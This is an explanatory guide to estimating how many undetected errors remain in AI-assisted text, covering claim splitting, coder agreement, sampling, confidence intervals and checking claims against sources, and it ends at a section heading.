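# How to Estimate the Rate of Undetected Errors in AI-Assisted Writing

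## What an undetected error is and how to count it

An undetected error is an error in published text that no editor, reader or source has reported to the publisher. Newspapers, encyclopedias and scientific journals all contain such errors. Nobody can list them all, because an error is no longer undetected once someone reports it, so an auditor has to estimate their number. The auditor closely checks a sample of text, or measures how much the existing checks miss, and calculates how many errors probably remain in the rest.

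Researchers began counting undetected errors in newspapers in the 1930s, and most of their methods also work for AI-assisted text. This is text that a language model drafted, rewrote, translated or summarised in whole or in part, whether or not a person then edited it. Its errors may differ in how easily they are noticed. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools on a reporting task using 300 documents about the US legal fight over TikTok. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. Their errors were mostly interpretations that the documents did not support, which the researchers consider harder to spot than a wrong date because they sound plausible.

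### Why known errors are a poor guide

If there are N errors and the publisher has a chance d of learning of each one, it will know of about N × d. Suppose a magazine knows of six errors in last month's articles. If it learns of three in every four errors, the articles contained about eight. If it learns of one in fifty, they contained about 300. A low count can therefore mean that the text has few errors or that the checking is weak.

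The chance of detecting an error can change a great deal while the text stays much the same. In *Let's Talk*, published in Nieman Reports, the journalism scholar Scott Maier writes that after National Public Radio adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting its mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. It is hard to believe that the broadcasts suddenly contained about twenty times as many errors. The New York Times averaged one published correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate took the rise as a sign of diligence, since the paper had begun to invite complaints by e-mail and a toll-free number. That is plausible, but the correction counts alone cannot confirm it, because N and d may both have changed.

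### Where an error can stop

An error can be caught at several stages. The writer may catch it while drafting, or an editor may catch it before publication. After that, a reader or a person named in the text has to notice it, complain to the publisher, and get a correction printed. Counts taken at different stages measure different things. According to Digiday, a 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by Der Spiegel's fact-checking department in a single issue. That number reflects the quality of the drafts and the diligence of the checkers, not how many errors readers still found in the published issue.

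Maier tracked how often people reported errors in ten US newspapers and how often the papers corrected them. His team sent 3,600 articles to people named in them. About 69% replied, and they marked factual errors in 1,220 stories. Only 130 of the people who found errors said they had told the newspaper. Their complaints led to four corrections, and the papers corrected another 19 of the 1,220 stories without a complaint from the person surveyed.

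In 126 stories, the newspaper had heard of an error but printed no correction. These errors were detected, so correcting them required someone to act on the complaint, not better checking. Subtracting the 130 stories with complaints and the 19 other corrected ones leaves 1,071, or 88%, in which the errors were undetected as far as the study could establish, though other readers may have complained about a few of them without getting a correction. "Undetected" here means unknown to the publisher. In all 1,071 stories, somebody had recognised the error, at the latest when the questionnaire arrived, but had not told the paper. Some thought the error was too small to bother with, while others expected no result or feared reprisal.

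### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three ratios describe any check. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of a checker's reported errors that are real. Prevalence is the share of claims that are wrong, whether or not anyone has noticed. The invented counts below are for one checker who reads 50 articles with 20 claims each.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
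|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reports an error | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Checker passes the claim | 6 | 954 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Recall is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and precision is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If the publisher repairs the 24 real errors, six remain, a rate of 0.6%.

The number of real errors equals the number of reports multiplied by precision and divided by recall. In the example, 40 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 30. Precision is fairly easy to estimate because a second person can re-examine the 40 reports. Estimating recall is much harder because the six missed errors are among the 960 claims that the checker passed.

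A checker's precision on one text is also a poor guide to its precision on another. In a cleaner text, with ten errors in 1,000 claims, the same checker would find eight errors at 80% recall and, at the same false-alarm rate as before, would also flag about 16 sound claims. Its precision would fall to about a third even though the checker had not changed.

### What counts as an error

An auditor has to settle some definitions before opening the first article, because decisions made halfway through tend to follow the results.

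The oldest of these choices is between objective and subjective errors. An objective error is a wrong name, number, date, quotation or other fact that can be checked against a record. A subjective error is a fault of emphasis, omission or context in a statement that may be literally true. The categories come from surveys that asked people named in newspaper articles to mark mistakes. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) gives US figures of 48% of stories with an objective error and 46.5% with a subjective one. About three in five stories had at least one error, so counting subjective errors as well as objective ones raises the share of stories with an error by about twelve percentage points.

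Objective errors are easier to agree on, which is why Maier tracked only these in his corrections study, as Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports. But the journalism researcher Tillinghast noted a dispute over which of the 14 traditional error types belong in which group. After comparing the views of sources and reporters, Tillinghast concluded that "much of what is perceived as error is instead a difference of opinion" (quoted by Porlezza and colleagues). A typical fault of AI text could belong to either group. In the TikTok study, a senator's opinion from a hearing became a plain statement about the app's dangers. Auditors could record that as a wrong fact, a missing attribution or a fault of emphasis, so they need a written rule for it.

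Unsupported claims are different from false ones. A claim is unsupported if the source cited for it does not contain it, whether or not the claim is true. An AI tool that describes a legal filing as "intended for legal practitioners", when nothing in the filing says so, has made an unsupported claim that may well be true. A source can also support a false claim. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of faults from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, describes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot gave NATO 30 members and left out Sweden. Copilot had accurately repeated a 2023 news story, but Sweden joined in 2024. Checking the claim only against its cited source would miss this error, so an auditor should record truth and support separately.

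Severity matters because most errors are small. The newspaper surveys used a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and US sources gave objective errors an average of 2.8. The BBC and its partners set a threshold at faults that could materially mislead the user. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 by the harm that could follow if nobody corrected them. These scales can't be converted into one another, but on any of them the choice of threshold changes the count. Hagar and colleagues rated half of their errors moderate and 14% alarming, so leaving out the mild ones would have reduced their total by more than a third. It is safest to record every error with its grade and publish the count at each level.

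### Per claim, per article or per thousand words

The same errors can produce very different rates depending on whether we count claims or articles. Suppose 3% of claims are wrong, each article contains 20 claims, and errors are independent. The probability that all 20 claims in an article are right is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so about 46% of articles contain at least one error.

In general, if a share p of claims is wrong and an article has n claims, the share of articles with an error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Length alone does much of the work:

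| Share of claims wrong | 10 claims per article | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 78% |

A rate per thousand words makes articles of different lengths comparable. If the 20 claims take up 800 words, an error rate of 3% of claims comes to 0.6 errors per article, or 0.75 per thousand words. But padding lowers this rate without correcting any errors. If a model expands the article to 1,200 words without adding a claim, the rate falls to 0.5.

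Errors are usually not independent. One misread document can cause errors in several sentences, and one careless article can contain a dozen errors while others contain none. Suppose 100 articles contain 60 errors. If the errors are independent, about 46 articles have at least one; if every faulty article has three, only 20 are faulty. Real data suggest that errors cluster. Maier's respondents marked 2,615 errors in roughly 2,480 stories. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 65% of the stories would have had at least one, but only 49% did. In the TikTok experiment, the published counts imply about 36 errors in 40 answers. If they had been scattered at random, 59% of the answers would have had at least one, but only 30% did.

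Clustering also makes it unreliable to convert an error rate per article into a rate per claim. If 30% of articles have an error and each article has 20 claims, reversing the formula gives a rate per claim of 1 − 0.70^(1/20), or about 1.8%. The true rate must be at least 1.5%, which is one error in each faulty article, but it could be far above 1.8% if the faulty articles contain many errors. An auditor who stops reading each article at the first error therefore cannot calculate the rate per claim. Auditors should finish every article and publish the number of claims and errors in each.

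### Splitting a passage into claims

Calculating an error rate per claim requires a list of the text's checkable claims, which are single statements that evidence could show to be right or wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, offer three tests for a good list. Each claim must follow from the text, meaning that it is true if the text is true. Together, the claims must cover everything in the text that evidence could verify, and each must keep the context it needs.

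To decide how much context a claim needs, they ask whether putting a missing detail back would change the verdict. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might reject it after finding that Smith opposes regulation of health care. That evidence wouldn't refute the original sentence, so the claim should mention the podcast and its subject.

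How finely to split a sentence into claims is harder to decide, and Metropolitansky and Larson decline to make fineness a test because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but it also implies that at least one state has such a ban and that California exists. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used a sentence that gives the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death and praises his "rich legacy" of films. Some automatic methods split it into five claims, while the researchers, splitting by hand, got 15, with the day, month and year as separate claims. If the year is wrong, the sentence's error rate is one in five by the automatic count and one in 15 by the manual count. An auditor who counted only the date and the place would get one in two.

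*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes the same difficulty using a population figure for France that applies to a certain year and excludes overseas departments. If the year is part of the claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong, even when the figure is correct. If the year is separated from the claim, the figure loses the context needed to check it. *TriQua* keeps the core statement and its qualifiers together for checking, then scores each as a separate unit, which allows partial credit.

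Over many texts, the way claims are split affects the measured error rate less than these single sentences suggest. Wanner and colleagues split the same 6,000 machine-written biographies in seven ways and had a model check the claims against Wikipedia. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the supported share from 24% to 35%. The 24% came from a grammar-based method that often garbled the text; only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. The other six methods gave between 33% and 35%, with the coarsest and finest of them both at 33%. But at 33% supported, 20 claims mean about 14 unsupported ones and 44 mean about 29. The rate per claim therefore depends fairly little on how finely the text is split, as long as the claims are faithful to it, while a count of "errors per article" is meaningless without the splitting rule.

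Language models can now split text into claims reasonably well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had drawn from 15 answers. One misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. People also agree tolerably well on how to split a text. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual claims in dialogue, an average of 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both. The annotators were editing a machine-drafted list, though, which must have made their lists more alike. An auditor can avoid much of the trouble with splitting by settling the claim list before checking begins and by using one splitting rule for all the texts in a comparison.

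### Opinion and omission

A list of checkable claims should leave out pure opinion. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, uses a language model to first remove the parts of a sentence that no evidence could verify. The model then sets aside any sentence whose meaning readers could not agree on from the context, and splits the rest into claims. Attributed opinions stay in, because a checker can look up whether the person named expressed them. A text full of vague sentences may look more accurate than it is, because its worst passages are never counted, so the results should include the number of sentences set aside.

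Omissions need to be counted separately because a list of a text's claims cannot include what the text leaves out. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can even raise its accuracy score by writing less. In the US newspaper figures, "essential information missing" was the most common complaint of any kind, at 28% of stories. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical notes and found a higher rate of omissions (3.45%) than of hallucinations (1.47%).

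Counting omissions requires a list, written in advance, of what the text should contain. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used 2,160 expected data points for medication histories, of which the AI scribe got 36 wrong and omitted ten. News articles have no standard set of data points, but an auditor can list a few essentials from the source documents before reading the article, then report omissions per article, separately from the rate of wrong claims.

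### Whether two coders agree

If two careful people apply the rules to the same claims and reach different verdicts, the error rate depends on who codes the claims. Two coders should therefore independently label at least part of the sample. Double coding everything is expensive, so researchers often double code only a subset. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), more than one annotator labelled 300 of 1,169 claims as true, false or lacking enough evidence, and a single annotator labelled each of the rest. Hagar and colleagues used one coder throughout, so they have no measure of how much their 30% depends on that person's judgement.

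Raw agreement flatters the coders when errors are rare, since two people who passed every claim without reading it would agree perfectly. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond kappa* defines from observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance. With p_o for the observed and p_e for the expected agreement,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, suppose two coders check 200 claims. Both mark eight as wrong, coder A alone marks four more, coder B alone marks six more, and both pass the other 182. They agree on 190 claims, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.95. Coder A marks 6% of claims as wrong and coder B marks 7%. By chance, they would both mark a claim with probability 0.06 × 0.07 and both pass it with probability 0.94 × 0.93, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is about 0.878.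 Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.59.

That is a modest score for 95% agreement, partly because few claims were marked wrong. If half the claims had been wrong, the same 95% would have given a kappa of 0.90. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this the prevalence paradox, and one example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* combines high agreement with a kappa below zero. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, stays close to the observed agreement when one category dominates, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows. For the 200 claims it is 0.94, which seems too high for this purpose because it mostly reflects the 182 claims that neither coder questioned. Of the 18 claims that at least one coder marked as wrong, both marked only eight. Anyone estimating an error rate needs that comparison, so an audit should report all four counts alongside any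 agreement statistic.

Written rules and practice can considerably improve agreement between annotators. In *FECT* (2025), a study of AI-generated claims about call-centre conversations, kappa between two annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.58 once a guideline required them to split each claim and separate its concrete parts from interpretation. Three annotators working with Metropolitansky and Larson practised deciding which sentences contained factual claims. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.72 in the last. High agreement still does not guarantee correct verdicts, because two annotators can overlook the same error.

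### The evidence available

An auditor can use several kinds of evidence, which reveal different errors. A document audit checks each claim against the documents that a text cites or relies on. It finds unsupported claims and misused sources but misses mistakes in the documents themselves. In a source survey, the auditor sends the published text to the people named in it and asks them to mark its errors. They know things that no document records, but only some reply, and each knows only part of the story. An auditor can also plant errors in a copy of a text to measure a checker's recall for errors of the planted kind. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate searches to estimate the total number of errors, including those that nobody found. The estimate is too low when all the searchers tend to miss the same errors. Corrections records include only errors that somebody noticed,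 reported and persuaded the publisher to admit, so they give a minimum count.

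## Drawing a sample that can represent the whole

An auditor can apply a sample's error rate to the rest of the text only if the sample resembles the rest of the text. A large sample does not help if the auditor drew it from unrepresentative passages.

### Listing the texts

A sampling frame is the list of texts from which an auditor draws the sample. For a news site, it might contain every article published between January and June, with its date, topic, length and the version that readers saw. Texts missing from the list cannot be selected, so the sample cannot represent them. If the auditor exports the list from the site's search page, it may lack articles that editors have withdrawn, which could well be the worst ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, had a similar problem estimating how many papers on the preprint server arXiv were machine-written. They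 could only get papers that the server had posted, not those that its moderators had rejected, so their estimates are probably too low.

The auditor also has to mark which texts are AI-assisted. Production logs are the best evidence, if the publisher's editing system records each use of a language model, but they miss text that a reporter pastes in from a private chatbot account. Disclosure depends on the writers' honesty and on what they count as AI assistance, so one may declare a grammar check while another doesn't mention a machine-translated interview. Outside auditors often have neither logs nor disclosures and have to use a detector, a program that predicts from the wording whether a model wrote a text, as one audit of American newspapers did.

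### How detector mistakes blur a comparison

Suppose a site has 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 are AI-assisted. A detector flags 80% of the AI-assisted articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | AI-assisted | Other | Total | AI-assisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 | 2.3% |

If 4% of claims are wrong in AI-assisted articles and 2% in the others, the flagged articles will have an error rate of 0.64 × 4% + 0.36 × 2%, or about 3.3%, and the unflagged ones about 2.0%. The measured difference will be 1.2 percentage points, although the real difference is two. If only 200 of the 10,000 articles were AI-assisted, three-quarters of the flagged ones would be false positives and the measured difference would be about half a point.

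An auditor who knows how often the detector errs can undo some of this. If f is the flagged share, a the false-alarm rate and b the share of AI-assisted texts that the detector misses, the true AI-assisted share is

(f − a) / (1 − a − b).

This is the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, which Elazar and Antoniak used. In the example, it gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or the correct 10%. Dividing the observed difference in error rates by 0.62, the gap between the 64% and the 2.3% in the table, likewise restores the two points. But this assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the accuracy of the text. If it tends to flag formulaic market reports, and these are unusually accurate or inaccurate whoever writes them, the corrected difference will still be wrong.

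The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because the auditor can run the detector on texts written before language models were widely used. Elazar and Antoniak did this with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of them. Alpha, a method that estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection from its adjectives, gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, though the true share was presumably close to zero for both. Without a separate correction for each type, Alpha would have shown a large gap between reviews and other papers even if none existed.

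Old texts can't show how many AI-assisted texts a detector misses, and Elazar and Antoniak assumed it missed none. Even a low false-alarm rate can matter when AI-assisted text is rare. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set their detectors to flag 1% of older articles, and the detectors flagged just over 5% of new English ones. If the false-alarm rate was still 1% for the new articles, people wrote up to about a fifth of those flagged.

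Results also depend on how much of each text the detector reads. When Elazar and Antoniak reran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers it had flagged from the title and abstract, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but others may be papers whose authors used a model only for the abstract, and these still count as AI-assisted under a definition that includes partial use.

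### Random selection and matched controls

Once the frame is labelled, the auditor numbers the texts, selects the sample with a random number generator, and keeps the seed so that others can repeat the draw. Picking articles that "look typical" can't replace random selection, because nobody yet knows what errors a typical article contains.

An error rate for AI-assisted text means little without a human-written comparison group. For each AI-assisted article in the sample, the auditor can randomly draw a human-written article on the same topic and of similar length. Without this matching, the comparison may mostly reflect what the newsroom uses AI for. If it uses AI for company earnings reports, which are full of figures, but not for theatre reviews, the two groups would differ in accuracy even if the model had no effect. The same problem arises on Wikipedia, where Brooks and colleagues found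 that flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. Such articles might contain more errors whether or not a model wrote them.

The auditor chose matched controls to resemble the AI-assisted articles, so they do not represent human-written text in general. Estimating the error rate of all human-written articles requires a separate random sample of them. People almost certainly wrote the articles from before 2022, but these can be poor controls because the staff may have changed since then and some of the documents needed to check them may have disappeared.

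### The interval around an error rate

If an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen claims and finds errors in 12, the estimated error rate is 3%. Another random sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval reflects this variation with a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of claims. It works badly when errors are rare. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The rate drops because finding one error in 592 claims gives an upper limit just below 0.5%, so every sample with exactly one error misses the true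 rate, whereas one error in 591 claims gives a limit just above it.

The Wilson interval is a better choice. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, notes that its lower limit can never be negative, unlike the textbook one. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of 40 or fewer, and for larger samples they found it very similar to the simpler formula that they prefer there.

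| Errors found | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 claims | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 3 in 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 12 in 400 | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 48 in 1,600 | 2.2% to 3.8% | 2.3% to 4.0% |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many claims. The size of the whole collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 1,600 claims give about as precise an estimate for a million articles as for ten thousand.

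### When the sample contains no errors

A text can contain errors even if a sample of its claims has none. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance of finding no error in n independent claims is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", an auditor who finds no errors in n claims can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without ever seeing a certain complication.

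No errors in 300 claims therefore still allows a rate of 1%, which in a collection of 40,000 claims would be 400 errors. For a single clean article of 20 claims, too few for the shortcut, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of almost 14%. (The Wilson interval for 0 in 300 goes up to 1.3% because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% for the upper end.)

The rule also depends on the auditor noticing any error in the sample. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them. An auditor who misses half of all errors can find no errors in a sample of fairly bad text, so the estimates need an adjustment for missed errors, which a later section explains.

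### Claims that share an article

These formulas treat every claim as a separate draw. But auditors usually draw articles and check all the claims in each. Because errors cluster within articles, 20 claims from one article are less informative than 20 claims from 20 articles.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike claims from the same article are. It is 0 if sharing an article makes no difference and 1 if the claims in any one article are either all right or all wrong. With m claims per article, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by the design effect:

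1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

For 20 claims per article and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A sample of 1,000 claims from 50 articles is therefore equivalent to about 1,000 / 2.9, or 345, independent claims. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* recommends using this effective sample size instead of n in the Wilson calculation. If the auditor found 30 errors in the 1,000 claims, the interval widens from 2.1%–4.3% to 1.7%–5.4%.

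The auditor can calculate the effective sample size from the articles' error rates without guessing the correlation. It equals p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the estimated error rate. When the articles have equal numbers of claims, that variance is the variance of the articles' error rates divided by the number of articles. If the 50 rates have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, the variance of the estimate is 0.065² / 50, or about 0.0000845. Dividing 0.03 × 0.97 by this gives an effective sample size of about 344. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would have been only about 3.8 points.

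Spreading the same number of claims over more articles makes the estimate more precise. Five random claims from each of 200 articles also make 1,000 claims, but the design effect falls to 1.4 and the effective sample size rises to about 714. However, the auditor has to open four times as many articles and can no longer say what share of articles contains an error. When articles differ in length, each article's result should count in proportion to its number of claims, or the short articles will have too much influence.

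The rule of three needs the same correction. If an auditor checks 300 claims from 15 articles and finds no errors, a design effect of 2.9 reduces the effective sample size to about 103 and raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 2.9%. The auditor has to take the within-article correlation from an earlier audit, because a sample without errors can't be used to estimate how errors cluster.

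### Oversampling the risky texts

A simple random sample may contain too few errors to study. Auditors can find more by dividing the collection into strata, such as news, sport and medical advice, and sampling the risky strata more heavily. Because this over-represents the risky strata, the auditor estimates the error rate of the whole collection by multiplying each stratum's error rate by its size, adding the results and dividing by the size of the collection.

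This correction can be large. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models each translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by a computed risk score, which used features such as how unusual the Pali passage was and how far a translation departed from the other two. Metzger then took the 500 translations ranked riskiest and 500 more from each of five lower bands. A panel of three models, which could also see an existing human translation into English, judged which of the 3,000 had major errors.

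| Risk band | Translations | Checked | Major errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 140 |
| Rest of riskiest fifth | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 205 |
| Least risky fifth | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | 1,363 |

The raw rate is 207 in 3,000, or 6.9%, with a Wilson interval of 6.0% to 7.9%. After reweighting, the estimate for the whole collection is 2.9%, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The intervals don't overlap because a confidence interval accounts for chance in the draw, but not for a sample that deliberately contains too many risky texts. About two-thirds of the errors found came from the top 500, which make up only 1% of all translations.

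Oversampling produced more errors to study, since a simple random sample of 3,000 would have contained only about 88. But the interval for the overall rate was about as wide as a simple random sample of that size would have given, so an auditor who only wants the overall rate can often skip oversampling.

The 2.9% also depends on the panel's judgement. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations as a check. The panel caught 85 of the 91 that Metzger considered major errors, but it also labelled as major another 32 that Metzger did not. The true rate may well be somewhat lower than 2.9%, but these figures can't be applied directly to the whole collection because many of the 500 were chosen for their difficulty.

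### Sampling what a checker passed

After an editor or a program has checked a text and the publisher has fixed what was flagged, the undetected errors are all among the claims that passed the check. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, and they address it with an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans agreed that the plaintiff would run one. The plaintiff would review a random sample drawn from the documents that no search term had matched and those it had read and judged irrelevant.

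Suppose a checker reads 40,000 claims from about 2,000 articles, flags 2,000 of the claims and passes the other 38,000. The auditor draws 300 of the passed claims at random and finds three errors, a rate of 1%, which suggests about 380 errors among all the passed claims. With so few errors, an exact 95% interval from the binomial distribution is a cautious choice. Its upper limit is the error rate at which the chance of finding three or fewer errors would be 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding three or more would be 2.5%. These limits are about 0.21% and 2.9%, or roughly 80 to 1,100 errors among the passed claims. No design effect is needed because claims drawn individually from so many articles will seldom come from the same one.

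Checking more claims narrows the range only slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in which a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten relevant ones. Even with a sample that size, the estimated number of missed documents ranges from 1,720 to 5,900.

They also warn against reading a low elusion rate as high recall. A checker with errors in only 1% of its passed claims may have found far fewer than 99% of all the errors. If 600 of the 2,000 flagged claims were wrong, the checker found 600 errors and missed about 380, so its recall was 61%. Using the ends of the interval, its recall could be from about 35% to 88%.

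The person examining the sample should not know that the first checker passed these claims, because knowing this encourages them to pass the claims again. The auditor can hide it by mixing in some claims that the first checker flagged. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second round in which the reviewers see the first decision and may change their minds, with a log of every change. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells document-review software, but this advice applies equally to human checkers.

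### Samples that mislead at any size

The easiest samples to collect are often the least representative. Complaints take no effort to collect, but Maier's survey showed that few people who find an error report it. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects. Their guidance, as described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports people send in. It recommends using an upper limit from the rule of three instead, although this can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

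Auditing only the text that a risk score or fact-checking program has flagged overstates the error rate and undercounts the errors. In Metzger's collection, the riskiest fifth had a major-error rate of 5.9%, about twice the overall rate, but contained only 40% of the major errors. The other 60% were spread thinly over 37,183 translations that looked safer. Adding a modest random sample of the unflagged text, and weighting its results by how much unflagged text there is, fixes both problems.

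Errors in popular articles mislead the most people, but auditing only those articles can underestimate the error rate, because they may have had more careful editing and more readers to report mistakes. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 articles get half of all the reading, and 1% of their claims are wrong, compared with 3% in the rest. If the articles are equally long, 2.9% of the site's claims are wrong, as are 2% of the claims people read. An audit of the 50 popular articles would report 1%, which is lower than both rates. An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate readers encounter can draw articles from the whole frame with a probability proportional to their page views.

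## Checking claims against the documents behind them

Once an auditor has a random sample of texts and a list of their claims, a document audit applies the same steps to each claim. The auditor confirms that the cited source exists, opens it, looks for the passage that bears on the claim, and records one of four verdicts:

- Supported: the source contains the claim, or simple arithmetic on the source's figures gives it.
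- Contradicted: the source contains something that cannot be true if the claim is true.
- Not found: the source neither contains the claim nor rules it out.
- Source unavailable: the source exists, but the auditor cannot read it.

Contradicted and not-found claims are both unsupported, but recording them separately is useful because a contradicted claim is much more likely to be false.

### From claim to verdict

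Confirming that a source exists can take more than one search. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders ran 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references. They classed 195, about 7%, as fabricated, but only 49% were correct in every detail. The ID number for PubMed, a medical database, was wrong in 1,020 references. Even if those included all 195 fabricated ones, at least 825 references were to real papers that an auditor could not have found by number alone. It is worth trying the title, author and journal before deciding that a paper does not exist.

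If a cited source really doesn't exist, the right verdict is "not found", with a note that the reference is invented. Recording it as "source unavailable" would treat the worst kind of citation as missing data.

The auditor should open the version of the source that the writer could have read. If a web page has changed since then, this means finding an archived copy. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of four AI assistants by public broadcasters, had journalists judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that assistants weren't penalised for not knowing about later events.

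A search for the claim's exact words will often miss the relevant passage, because the source may use a synonym, a table or a different unit. The auditor has to read the parts of the document where the information ought to be before recording "not found". *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* similarly advises scientists to check that a cited paper supports the specific claim, not just that it exists. If the auditor copies the relevant passage and its page number into the record, a second coder can review the verdict quickly.

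### An example

Suppose an AI-assisted article contains this invented paragraph, with a footnote for each of the first three sentences:

> Eastmere's ferry terminal closed in March 2024 after inspectors found corrosion in 14 of its 40 support piles. Repairs will cost £2.6 million. Passenger numbers had already fallen by a third since 2019. "We had no choice," harbour master Ruth Aldous told the council.

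| Claim | Source | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terminal closed in March 2024 | Inspection report | A recommendation to close, with no date | Not found |
| Inspectors found corrosion in 14 of 40 piles | Inspection report | Corrosion in 14 of 60 piles | Contradicted |
| Repairs will cost £2.6 million | Council budget paper | The same figure, on page 3 | Supported |
| Passenger numbers fell by a third after 2019 | News article | A dead link and no archived copy | Source unavailable |
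| Aldous told the council, "We had no choice" | None cited | A recording of the meeting: "We had very little choice" | Contradicted |

Four claims have a footnote, and the auditor could read the source for three of them. Two of those three claims (67%) are unsupported. The figure would be two in four (50%) if the missing news article supported its claim, and three in four (75%) if it did not. An audit should publish this range, or at least the number of unavailable sources. Dead links are probably not a random selection of all links, so leaving them out can bias the result.

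The auditor then looks for evidence beyond the footnotes. Council minutes show that the terminal closed on 11 March, so the first claim is true although its source doesn't contain it. A month before the article appeared, the council also signed a £3.4 million repair contract, which makes the third claim false even though its source supports it.

### Why "not found" does not mean "false"

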